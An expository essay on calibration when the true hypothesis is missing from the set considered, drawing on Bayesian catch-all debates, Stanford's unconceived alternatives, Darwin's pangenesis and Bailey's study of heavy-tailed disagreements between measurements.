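# Calibration when the right hypothesis was never considered

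## What calibration measures, and what an incomplete list does to it

Calibration is how closely a reasoner's confidence matches how often the reasoner is right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days is calibrated at that level if it rains on about seventy of them. Meteorologists and psychologists have used calibration for decades to judge human forecasters, and computer scientists now use it to judge machine-learning models.

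Most such judgements divide confidence among a list of candidates, as when a doctor weighs several diagnoses or an accident investigator weighs several causes. Sometimes the true answer is not on the list. That does not by itself make the doctor overconfident, because she may sense that none of the diagnoses fits and say so. She is overconfident if her confidence in the listed diagnoses stays high anyway. This problem matters most in unprecedented situations, where nobody has a tested list to start from.

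### Confidence against accuracy

Nobody can judge calibration from one forecast. If a person gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and it proves false, the 0.7 may still have been reasonable. But if a judge gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 prove true, something is plainly wrong with the assessments, as Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) point out in *Calibration of Probabilities*. They therefore define calibration over the long run. A person is calibrated if, among all the statements they give a particular probability, the proportion that is true equals that probability. For example, 80% of the claims they hold at 0.8 should be true. If only 70% are, the person is overconfident, and if 95% are, underconfident.

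Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the same condition for a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories:

P(the answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite set of forecasts can test this at every value of p, so researchers sort forecasts into ranges of confidence, called bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example with nine pictures, each of a cat, a dog or a toad. For each picture, a program assigns a probability to each animal, and the three probabilities sum to one. The program's answer is the animal with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

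| Confidence range | Pictures | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The expected calibration error is the average of the gaps, each weighted by the share of forecasts in its bin. Here it is (2/9 × 0.045) + (4/9 × 0.063) + (3/9 × 0.200), or about 0.104. A perfectly calibrated program would score zero. The error includes the size of each gap but not its direction. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, when that difference is positive. Over all nine pictures, the program's average confidence is 0.716 and its accuracy is 0.667, so it is overconfident by about 0.05. That is about half the calibration error, because the program was underconfident in the middle range, which offsets part of its overconfidence at the top.

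The calibration error depends on the choice of bins. With bins half as wide, the same nine forecasts give about 0.18. A low error also doesn't prove skill. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures are of cats, and a program that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has a calibration error of zero. The program lacks resolution, the ability to sort cases into groups with different rates of success. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a standard score for forecasts that Murphy split into separate terms in 1973, one for calibration and another for resolution. Both properties matter when the list of hypotheses is incomplete.

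### The hypothesis set and the catch-all

Suppose a tenth picture shows a fox. The program still has to divide a total probability of one among cat, dog and toad. Its answer will be wrong, and its confidence in that answer will be at least one third, since three numbers that sum to one cannot all be smaller than that.

Cat, dog and toad make up the program's hypothesis set, the possibilities to which it assigns probability. One way to allow for foxes is to add a catch-all, the hypothesis that every hypothesis specified so far is false. The philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, stress that the catch-all has no content beyond "none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses", so it makes no definite prediction about what anyone will observe.

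In Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme, reserving probability for a catch-all, which covers every hypothesis not on the list, shrinks each listed probability by the same factor, one minus the catch-all's share. For example, a mechanic looking at a car that will not start gives a flat battery 0.6, an empty tank 0.3 and a broken starter motor 0.1. If the mechanic then reserves 0.25 for unlisted causes, each probability is multiplied by 0.75, so the battery drops to 0.45, the tank to 0.225 and the starter motor to 0.075. The three now total 0.75 instead of 1, but the battery is still twice as probable as the tank and six times as probable as the starter motor. Philosophers dispute whether anyone could have good grounds for 0.25 or any other figure, and Wenmackers and Romeijn decline to give the catch-all a definite number.

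Leaving out the catch-all also has a drawback, as their example of a food inspector shows. The inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against food poisoning. Each dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. The inspector orders five dishes and checks each with a test strip, and all five strips come up positive. The chance of five positives is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful (0.01 to the fifth power) and about three in ten thousand if it is careless (0.2 to the fifth). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the evidence under it, then rescales the results to sum to one. Starting from even odds, the inspector becomes more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

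Then the inspector realises that the strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive whatever the food. If this possibility had started with the same probability as the other two, it would now have more than 99.9% of the probability, and the careless kitchen about 0.03%. The evidence still favours a careless kitchen over a careful one by about three million to one. But it fitted both hypotheses badly, and the earlier near-certainty came from rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Standard Bayesian reasoning has no step for adding the contaminated strips afterwards, because a hypothesis outside the set has in effect a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

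The inspector did have a warning, because the evidence was very improbable under every listed hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that this may be reason enough to look for a new one. An inspector who noticed it could have lowered their confidence before thinking of the strips. But there is no such warning when a false hypothesis happens to fit the evidence well.

### How omission lowers accuracy

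A short derivation connects gaps in the list to calibration. Take all the cases in which a reasoner backs a listed hypothesis at one particular level of confidence, say 90%. In some share of these cases, the omission rate m, the truth is not in the hypothesis set, and the reasoner is bound to be wrong. In the remaining share, 1 − m, the truth is on the list, and the reasoner picks it with accuracy q. Overall,

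accuracy = q × (1 − m) + 0 × m = q(1 − m).

Suppose the truth is missing from the list in 20% of cases (m = 0.2), and the reasoner is right in 90% of the others (q = 0.9). If it always states 90% confidence, it is right only 72% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Its confidence matches its accuracy when the truth is on the list, so the 18-point shortfall comes entirely from the cases where the truth is missing.

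Better judgement about the listed hypotheses cannot make up the difference. Even a reasoner who never errs when the truth is listed (q = 1) is right only 80% of the time, so nobody can be calibrated at a confidence above 1 − m. To be calibrated at 99%, a person must have left the truth off the list for at most 1% of the claims they hold at that confidence, which is a demanding standard for a list drawn up in an unfamiliar situation.

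The m in the formula is the omission rate at one level of confidence. The omission rate over all cases can mislead. Suppose the truth is missing from the list in 200 of 1,000 cases, and a reasoner gets 90% of the other 800 right, for 720 right answers, or 72% of the total. If the reasoner reports 90% confidence every time, they are overconfident by the 18 points just described. If they report 72% every time, their calibration is perfect, but as uninformative as that of the program that always answers "cat".

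Now suppose the reasoner notices that something is off in 300 of the cases, including all 200 in which the truth is missing. It reports 30% confidence in those 300 and stays at 90% in the other 700. Among the 300, it is right in 90 of the 100 cases where the truth is on the list, so its accuracy is 90 out of 300, or 30%. Among the 700, it is right 630 times, or 90%. The list is no more complete than before and the reasoner still gets 720 answers right, but its confidence now matches its accuracy at both levels. The omission rate is two thirds where confidence is low and zero where it is high. A reasoner with an incomplete list can therefore be calibrated if its confidence drops when the truth is missing.

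In the same example, reserving 0.2 for a catch-all in every case lowers 90% to 72%, because it multiplies the listed probabilities by 0.8, a factor of the same form as the one in the formula. The catch-all's probability is in effect a forecast of the omission rate. A fixed forecast can repair calibration on average if it matches the actual rate, but it doesn't help identify which of the thousand conclusions to distrust. For that, the reserve has to be larger in the cases where the list has failed.

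### Four ways to miss the truth

"The right answer was never considered" can describe several failures, and they do not all enter the formula in the same place.

The most severe problem is that the reasoner cannot represent the truth at all. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give the example of early industrialists, who could not have weighed a global greenhouse effect because it lay outside the science of their day. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) describes someone who has never heard of short stories, receives a wrapped book, and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. If the book contains short stories, dividing probability carefully between novel and poems will not help.

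Probably far more often, the reasoner could represent the truth but does not think of it. The cognitive scientist Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, separates a latent hypothesis space, which contains everything a reasoner is able to represent, from an explicit one, which contains the hypotheses the reasoner is actually weighing. She compares the latent space to what an English typewriter with unlimited paper could produce, which includes *The Tempest* but not a painting by Vermeer or a poem in Russian. At any moment, only some of the possible documents exist on paper. The food inspector had the concept of a contaminated strip but had not considered it. Lacking a concept and failing to think of it both raise the omission rate. Steele and Stefánsson, who care about decisions, treat the two together. They count a person as aware of a possibility only if he or she could factor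 it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. They also think the line between a missing concept and a lapse of attention is far from sharp.

Considering the truth and dismissing it is a different error from never considering it. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) Taxonomy* (2023), a scheme for locating errors in medical diagnosis, has one entry for failing to consider the diagnosis, or considering it late, and another for giving it too little weight. A doctor who puts the true disease at 2% has still considered it, so the mistake lowers q and leaves m unchanged. The two errors can look identical from the outside. A doctor who says 90% and is right 72% of the time might have q at 0.9 and m at 0.2, or q at 0.72 and m at zero. A longer list of hypotheses would help only in the first case.

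Finally, someone else may give the reasoner a list that lacks the truth. Lichtenstein and colleagues illustrate the usual formats of quiz question with the word "absinthe". An open question asks what absinthe is, while a closed one offers choices, such as a precious stone or a liqueur. If a Caribbean island replaces the liqueur, every available answer is wrong, even for a person who knows that absinthe is a drink. In the formula, the supplied list then replaces the hypothesis set and m equals one, although the person may know the truth. One common format requires the person to pick the likelier of two options and state a probability of at least 0.5. If neither option is right, accuracy is zero, so the format forces overconfidence of at least 50 percentage points. A fair test has to let the person abstain, for example by answering "none of these", or state a very low probability.

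### What would count as evidence

Overconfidence alone doesn't show that a reasoner's list of hypotheses was incomplete, because weighing a complete list poorly can also produce it. It is more useful to compare the same reasoner's confidence when the true hypothesis is on the list and when it is missing.

Supplied lists make that comparison easiest, since an experimenter can remove the right answer and measure how confidence changes. But the person or model under test may already know the missing answer, and spotting a faulty list is a different skill from suspecting a possibility one has never thought of. Tasks in which reasoners must produce their own candidates come closer to testing the second skill. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, draw the same contrast between hypotheses that a task supplies and hypotheses that people must generate. In open-ended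 tasks, the experimenter can measure how often the right answer is omitted but can't control it, and needs a record of every candidate to distinguish a right answer that never came up from one that the reasoner dismissed.

Experimenters can't write a question whose answer nobody can yet represent. Evidence about that case has to come from history, from theories and accidents where the missing possibility was discovered later, and people's confidence at the time often has to be reconstructed. Mathematicians can also prove how a given rule for revising probabilities behaves when every hypothesis in the set is false, and the proof holds for whoever or whatever follows the rule.

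## What the history of science shows about theories and errors nobody considered

People working on a problem usually can't tell whether the truth is missing from the hypotheses they are considering. Historians often can, because they know which theories scientists came up with later. When a scientist accepted one theory over its rivals, historians can check whether the theory that eventually replaced it was among those rivals. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has used such cases to argue that scientists often fail to consider serious possibilities, and that today's scientists probably do so too. Physicists also publish margins of error with their measurements, and later measurements show how often those margins were too narrow.

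### Stanford's argument

Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, uses a detective story to show that reasoning by elimination is sometimes perfectly sound. If one of five suspects in a secluded manor must have committed the murder, and the evidence clears four, the fifth is guilty. This works because the detective knows who was in the manor, but scientists asking what matter is made of don't have a complete list of possible answers.

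Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, first set out the argument, which he developed in a 2006 book, *Exceeding Our Grasp*. It has five steps:

1. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals or found them improbable.
2. This method is reliable only if they considered all the serious rivals.
3. Past scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of serious rivals that the evidence of their day supported about as well, and that later scientists accepted.
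4. Today's scientists are probably no better at thinking of every rival, so today's theories probably have unconceived alternatives too.
5. People should therefore use theories that rest on such eliminations as tools for prediction, without believing that they are true.

The word "serious" excludes far-fetched possibilities, such as a demon who feeds everyone false experiences. Stanford counts a past alternative as serious if a scientific community later accepted it.

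Stanford's target is scientific realism, the view that the best scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. Earlier opponents of realism looked for pairs of theories that no possible evidence could separate. Newton's physics, for example, makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Convincing pairs of this kind are rare, but Stanford's argument needs only rivals that fit the evidence collected so far. Later evidence may show which is right, but by then there will be new rivals that nobody has thought of. Stanford calls this "recurrent, transient" underdetermination, where underdetermination means that the evidence does not settle which theory is right. In one of his examples, the evidence people had when they accepted Aristotle's account of motion also supported the later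 accounts of Descartes and Newton.

Others raised this worry before Kyle Stanford did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, John Stuart Mill warned in the nineteenth century that even when a hypothesis explains all the known facts, a thousand others that human minds are not equipped to conceive might explain them equally well. The physicist Pierre Duhem asked whether anyone could rule out that light was something other than a stream of particles or a wave.

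Stanford's argument is closest to Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection of 1989, which targets inference to the best explanation. In this kind of inference, scientists collect some hypotheses, rank them by how well they explain the evidence, and conclude that the top one is probably true. If the true hypothesis is not among them, the top one is only the best of a bad lot. Van Fraassen raised this as a possibility, whereas Stanford offers historical evidence that it happens. Peter Lipton, a defender of inference to the best explanation, replied that the objection concedes too much by granting that scientists rank theories reliably. Reliable ranking requires background theories that are roughly true, so a critic who accepts the rankings cannot doubt everything scientists believe. Lipton's reply may answer a general doubt about science, but it doesn't show that any particular list of hypotheses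 is complete.

### Darwin, Galton and Weismann

Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, examines pangenesis, a theory of heredity that Charles Darwin published in 1868. In this theory, every cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing, and gather in the reproductive organs. Parents pass on dormant gemmules, which become active in the offspring and direct growth. The theory explained why children resemble their parents, since they receive their parents' gemmules, and why a trait can skip generations, since gemmules can lie dormant. It could also explain how organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, which Darwin believed they do.

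In this theory, the parent's body causes the features of the child's body. A parent's nose sheds nose gemmules, which build the child's nose. In modern genetics, the parent's nose plays no part, and the two noses are similar because both developed from copies of the same hereditary material. Darwin did not conceive of such a common cause, although it would have explained family resemblance just as well. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, add that he failed to see it as a serious contender even after Francis Galton presented a common-cause theory. From then on, Darwin's error was closer to misjudging a hypothesis than to never encountering it.

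Galton also overlooked some possibilities, as Ruhmkorff (2011) summarises in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. He did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on the others present, or that hereditary material might direct an organ's growth without turning into the organ. August Weismann, a later theorist, did not conceive that specialised cells could each keep a complete copy of the organism's hereditary information, as skin and liver cells do.

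Historians seldom know how confident a scientist was, but Darwin's letters show how he felt about pangenesis, his theory of heredity. He called it a "provisional hypothesis" in public, but in February 1868 he told the botanist Joseph Hooker that if the theory was now stillborn, he felt sure it would reappear at some future time. He was privately confident even though the correct explanation was not among the hypotheses he had considered.

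Other biologists were more cautious. Novick and Scholl quote George Henry Lewes, who granted that pangenesis surpassed earlier attempts but objected that its elements were all unproven inferences. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns, starting with the existence of the gemmules. Neither objection relied on a better theory of heredity. The critics noticed that the only reason to believe in gemmules was how much they would explain, so they withheld belief. They also had reason to doubt the theory because, according to *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010), Darwin had worked it out in the 1840s and it no longer fitted the cell biology of the 1860s.

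Lewes and Delpino therefore show that people can keep their confidence low when the true theory is not among those considered, even if nobody can name it. Novick and Scholl think the two were applying a general standard, under which biologists accept a cause only if they have evidence that it exists and can produce the effect, beyond how well it explains the facts. But the same standard also delayed the acceptance of correct theories. By 1903 Walter Sutton had proposed that chromosomes could explain the known patterns of inheritance, yet the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan still treated the matter as open in 1915. The decisive evidence came from Calvin Bridges, who studied rare cases in which a mother's two X chromosomes fail to separate, so that some eggs carry both and others carry neither. Offspring from these eggs took their eye colour from whichever parent had supplied the X chromosome.

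Biologists were equally slow to accept that genes are made of DNA. In 1952 Daniel Mazia, who by then favoured DNA, warned that biologists were "scarcely in a position to formulate the alternatives". His caution was sensible, but biologists were already considering the correct hypothesis. A strict standard of evidence protects against unconceived alternatives partly by lowering confidence in every hypothesis, including correct ones. These cases don't show that biologists could tell when their list of hypotheses was incomplete.

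### Do past failures carry over to present theories?

Some critics accept Stanford's history but deny that it matters. In *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) calls the argument a "novel red herring". Realists already had to answer the pessimistic induction, an older argument that today's successful theories are probably false because most successful theories of the past were. They usually answer that parts of the old theories survived. For example, physicists have changed their minds about electrons many times but kept the idea that electrons carry negative charge. Chakravartty argues that if the surviving parts were true, it doesn't matter that nobody had conceived of the later theories.

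Stanford replies that this defence is of little use, because people can identify the surviving parts only afterwards, and a physicist of 1900 needed to know which parts to trust in 1900. Chakravartty proposes a test that scientists could apply at the time, which is to trust a property once they know enough about its effects to manipulate it systematically. Using this test changes which claim a scientist has to judge. The omission rate (the share of cases in which the truth is missing from the list) may be high for complete theories of the electron and low for the claim that electrons have negative charge, so a scientist could reasonably be much more confident of the claim about charge.

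Magnus defends Stanford's argument against the charge that it is a red herring. A realist can answer the pessimistic induction, which generalises about theories, by saying that today's theories are better tested. Stanford generalises about scientists, so a realist would have to show that today's scientists are better at thinking of every alternative. But Magnus also thinks Stanford sometimes claims too much, because the argument applies only to theories that scientists reached by eliminating alternatives, and only if they lacked good reason to think they had considered them all. The belief that gravity bends the light of distant stars, for instance, rests on observations of the Sun during eclipses and on the Sun being a typical star, not on eliminating rivals.

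Magnus also questions how Stanford decides that a past alternative was serious. Every moving object that physicists had observed by 1785 was too slow to reveal the effects of special relativity. Einstein's theory would have fitted their data as well as Newton's, but nothing then known gave anyone a reason to take it seriously. Magnus argues that if later acceptance makes a theory serious in retrospect, people today would have to worry about every wild idea that scientists might someday accept. Stanford's criterion is harder to fault when the question is only about calibration, because a physicist of 1785 who was 99% sure that Newton's laws held at every speed was wrong, however reasonable the belief.

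Another reply is that a scientific community can think of alternatives that individual scientists miss. The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith point out that Stanford's detailed cases concern single scientists in what was then a small field. Modern science has many more people, who exchange ideas faster, and the community fairly soon thought of the alternatives that Darwin, Galton and Weismann had missed.

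Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, argues that modern science has become worse at exploring radical ideas. Early scientists were mostly amateurs with their own money or a patron, so they could pursue whatever they liked. During the nineteenth century, professionals took over, and their living depended on what colleagues thought of their work. After the Second World War, governments began to fund research through proposals that other scientists review. Stanford argues that large projects further narrowed what scientists could pursue. He cites a 2000 experiment by Resch and colleagues in which reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments higher than made-up studies of unorthodox ones, although the evidence in both was equally strong. Faster communication may not help, because in Kevin Zollman's models of scientific communities it speeds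 up agreement but raises the risk that everyone settles on a mistaken view too early.

That evidence mostly concerns how scientists treat unusual ideas once somebody has proposed them. It doesn't measure how many ideas nobody proposes. Forber and Godfrey-Smith don't measure that either, so the two sides disagree about whether the omission rate has risen or fallen without an estimate of the rate at any date.

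### Choosing the cases

Stanford draws on three theorists of heredity from a period of about 25 years, which is a small sample from which to judge all of science. Their theories were also rather weak by modern standards, since they explained known facts but made few new testable predictions. Weismann did predict that germ cells would receive half the parent cell's hereditary material, but Edouard van Beneden had already observed such a division. We may learn little from their failures about theories that have predicted measurements to many decimal places. Stanford defends his choice of biology by saying that he expected missing alternatives to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics.

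Ruhmkorff finds a deeper problem in Stanford's choice of cases, which were theories that later scientists abandoned. If scientists are good at comparing the theories they already have but poor at inventing new ones, then the replacement for an abandoned theory will usually be one that nobody had conceived when scientists adopted the old one. A historian who looks only at abandoned theories will therefore find an unconceived alternative almost every time, whether such alternatives are common or rare.

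A historian can't estimate the omission rate by studying only theories that were later replaced. Suppose scientists in 1870 were confident of 100 theories, and later scientists replaced 40 of them with ideas nobody had in 1870. The omission rate for the 100 is then at least 40%, and it could be higher because some of the 60 surviving theories may also be false. If later scientists had replaced only 4, the minimum would be 4%. In both cases, a historian who studied only the replaced theories would find a missing alternative 100% of the time.

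Stanford's three theories also all concern heredity. Ruhmkorff argues that this cuts the effective sample to one, because the theories compete to explain the same facts and at most one in the series can be right. The cases show that scientists often fail to notice plausible alternatives when they exist, but not how many exist. If each field has only a few plausible theories, past failures could even be encouraging, because scientists would have already worked through most of the wrong ones. Ruhmkorff doesn't claim to know that this is so, and accepts that realists still need to give evidence that few alternatives remain. Stanford concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that history offers only fallible evidence.

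Ruhmkorff's later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, examines the argument's scope. Stanford wants to doubt only fields in which scientists cannot survey all the possibilities. But if people are bad at judging when they have run out of possibilities, they will also be bad at judging which fields to doubt. Better evidence might come from a theory that stays stable for generations while well-funded scientists try hard to find rivals. Today's scientists would not live to see that evidence, much as the masons who began a cathedral never saw it finished.

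A useful estimate of the omission rate would need a sample of theories chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as every theory in the textbooks of a given year, and a record of how confident people were in them. Magnus doubts that even a large set of case studies would yield one meaningful percentage, because scientists rely on elimination in such different circumstances. Measurements are easier to count than theories, and they often come with a stated confidence.

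### What published error bars reveal

A physicist who reports a length as 80 ± 3 millimetres is making a kind of forecast. The 3 is the standard uncertainty, which appears on a graph as an error bar. If errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the true value lies within one standard uncertainty of the reported value about 68% of the time and within two about 95% of the time. The physicist calculates the uncertainty by estimating and combining each source of error they can think of, so the total leaves out any source they haven't thought of.

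The statistician Youden observed in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of their estimated errors. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) compared older measurements of constants such as the speed of light with newer, more precise ones. They counted a surprise whenever the new result lay more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old result. This would happen about 2% of the time if the old uncertainties were right and the new result was nearly exact. Newer results often fell outside the old error bars.

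Two of their examples show how different the causes can be. When Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge in 1912, he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Fifteen years later, physicists found that his result was off by 0.6%, three times the uncertainty he had estimated. Viscosity was already part of his calculation, so he had misjudged a known factor. The other example is a number that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. The six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had found a fault in the experiments that explained the difference. Agreement among several teams is therefore weak evidence that they have listed every source of error, since they may all have left out the same one.

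Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, carried out a much larger study, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. They came from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics, and exercises in which many laboratories measure the same thing. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements. Bailey did not need to know the true values, because he compared the measurements in pairs:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

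Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results and u₁ and u₂ their standard uncertainties. For example, 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4 differ by 20, and their combined uncertainty is √(9 + 16) = 5, so z is 4. The table gives the percentage of pairs that disagreed by more than two, three and five combined uncertainties. Bailey also checked seven fundamental constants separately.

| Type of measurement | z above 2 | z above 3 | z above 5 |
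|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Seven fundamental constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Expected from the normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

Small disagreements were somewhat more common than the error bars implied, and large ones were far more common. In nuclear physics, particle physics and medicine, 38% to 47% of pairs differed by more than one combined uncertainty, against an expected 32%. Fewer than one pair in a million should differ by more than five combined uncertainties, but one in fifty did in medicine, and about one in eight did in the comparisons between laboratories.

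Unlisted sources of error would produce this pattern, because even a small rate of omissions makes claims of near-certainty much less reliable while barely affecting modest claims. Suppose an unlisted source pushes 3% of measurements far from the truth, and the error bars are right for the rest. The share of true values within one standard uncertainty then falls from 68% to about 66%, which few people would notice. But the share more than five uncertainties away rises from less than one in a million to about 3%.

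Bailey describes a case from the Large Electron Positron collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. For its first five years, no one realised that passing trains affected its measurements of the Z boson's mass. Better monitoring then revealed odd changes in the magnetic field, and a long investigation traced them to current leaking from the railway and flowing through the accelerator's vacuum pipe. In another case, a ring that positioned samples at a US national laboratory slipped slowly over 35 years, which distorted the laboratory's measurements of radioactive half-lives.

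Researchers try to catch such faults by checking whether the result changes when they change the conditions. Bailey built a simple model of this process. Large hidden errors are more likely to show up in a check than small ones, but with only a few independent checks, some large ones go undetected. If hidden errors of size t occur with a frequency proportional to 1/t^α, and researchers make N independent checks, the disagreements should roughly follow a Student-t distribution. This is a bell-shaped curve whose tails are thicker than those of a normal curve, especially when its parameter ν is low. In the model, ν is about N − 1 + α. Bailey's data gave values from about 1.6 for the comparisons between laboratories to 3.3 for medicine. If α is 1, a ν of 3 corresponds to only three truly independent checks. The model shows that hidden errors could explain the data, but other mechanisms could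 too.

Plain mistakes are one alternative explanation. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31. In medicine, two studies may disagree because they measured different things. The largest conflict in Bailey's medical data was about fever after two types of whooping-cough vaccine, where the studies differed in their patients and in how they defined minor side effects. Researchers may also list a source of error but underestimate it, as Millikan did. Bailey thinks other explanations are less likely. If every researcher understated the uncertainty by the same factor, the bell curve would be wider but its tails would not be so thick. Selective publication could explain the tails only if millions of studies went unpublished for each false result at five uncertainties. Old, careless work is not the cause either, because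 leaving out measurements from before 2000 made little difference for most of the data.

The rate of large disagreements is therefore not an omission rate. Mistakes and misjudged sources of error would push it above the true figure, while errors that both measurements share would push it below, because they don't make the results disagree. Bailey found signs of shared errors in physics, where results published close together in time agreed better than results published years apart.

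Bailey's study of error bars avoids the worst of the selection problem in Stanford's cases, because it counted measurements that agreed as well as those that clashed. But the sample is still selective. Beauchemin and Staley (2026) point out in *Uncertainty* that many measurements come with no estimate of uncertainty, and Bailey could not include these. The organisers of one comparison between laboratories withheld the results for one quantity because some participants had reported "incorrect results".

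The study also leaves out quantities that scientists had measured fewer than five times. Bailey's most reliable group came from six leading national laboratories that measured standards such as length and mass, shared their methods and compared results regularly. Their ν was about 10, which still implies disagreements of more than five uncertainties about a thousand times as often as the normal distribution does. When the same laboratories analysed chemical samples, such as mercury in salmon, ν fell to about 2. Bailey expects the tails to be thicker still in measurements at the frontier, because every change that makes an instrument more sensitive can also introduce a new error that nobody has thought of.

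## Can "none of my hypotheses" be given a probability?

If people often leave the truth off their lists of hypotheses, it seems sensible to reserve some probability for a catch-all, which stands for everything not on the list. Statisticians and philosophers have disputed since at least the 1960s whether anyone can give the catch-all a meaningful probability. They also disagree about how to redistribute that probability when someone thinks of a new hypothesis.

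### Bayes' theorem with a catch-all

Suppose a reasoner has two named hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and a catch-all, C. After evidence E, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of H₁ as

P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁)P(E | H₁) / [P(H₁)P(E | H₁) + P(H₂)P(E | H₂) + P(C)P(E | C)].

P(H₁) is the prior, the probability of H₁ before the evidence. P(E | H₁) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing that evidence if H₁ is true. A named hypothesis often determines its own likelihood, as when a fair coin gives heads a chance of one half. But "something else" predicts nothing definite, so nobody can work out P(E | C) from it. That term is in the denominator, and without it the reasoner cannot calculate the updated probability of H₁ or any other hypothesis on the list.

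Suppose the priors are 0.5 for H₁, 0.4 for H₂ and 0.1 for the catch-all, and the evidence had a 2% chance of appearing under H₁ and 1% under H₂. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.010 for H₁ and 0.004 for H₂. If the catch-all's likelihood is 0.01, it contributes 0.001, so the total is 0.015 and the posterior probability of H₁ is 0.67. If its likelihood is 0.5, it contributes 0.05, so the total is 0.064 and the posterior probability of H₁ is 0.16.

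| Likelihood under the catch-all | H₁ | H₂ | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

So a reasoner who knows exactly what H₁ and H₂ predict still can't say whether H₁ has a probability of 9% or 71%. They can say that H₁ is 2.5 times as probable as H₂, because the unknown term changes only the denominator, which is the same for both.

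The last column matters most for calibration, because the catch-all should gain probability when the true hypothesis is missing from the list. It does so only if its likelihood is higher than the prior-weighted average likelihood of the named hypotheses, which here is 0.014/0.9, or about 0.016. To detect an incomplete list using Bayes' theorem, a reasoner therefore needs some idea of how probable the evidence would be if the true hypothesis were not on the list.

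The likelihood of the catch-all, "none of my hypotheses", is sometimes easy to find. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, discusses an example from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush in which the hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant and the evidence is a positive test. The catch-all is that Mary is not pregnant, and its likelihood is the test's false positive rate. Nobody has a comparable figure for the hypothesis that the Standard Model, physicists' accepted theory of fundamental particles, is false.

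In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Salmon explains that the catch-all for a scientific theory is a long "or" statement covering every theory that nobody takes seriously or has thought of yet. Some of these theories would make the evidence certain, and others would make it almost impossible. The catch-all's likelihood is an average over all of them, weighted by their probabilities, so knowing that at least one of them fits the evidence perfectly doesn't help much. Salmon concludes that estimating this likelihood would mean guessing the future history of science.

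### Barnard against Savage

The British statistician George Barnard raised the problem in a debate with Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics. The probabilities of a set of hypotheses sum to one only if the set includes every possibility. Barnard (1962), in *The “catch-all” factor*, denied that anyone can list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. He preferred to report only likelihoods, which can be used to compare two hypotheses and don't have to sum to one.

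Savage replied that a list of hypotheses can always be completed by adding "something else". He granted that the likelihood of the data under "something else" would be "particularly vague", but he thought the prior probability of "something else" was usually very small. His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Asking for the melting point assumes there is one, but the metal might turn straight into a gas or soften gradually like glass. A chemist can still calculate how probable each temperature is, given that there is a melting point, without using the probability that there isn't one.

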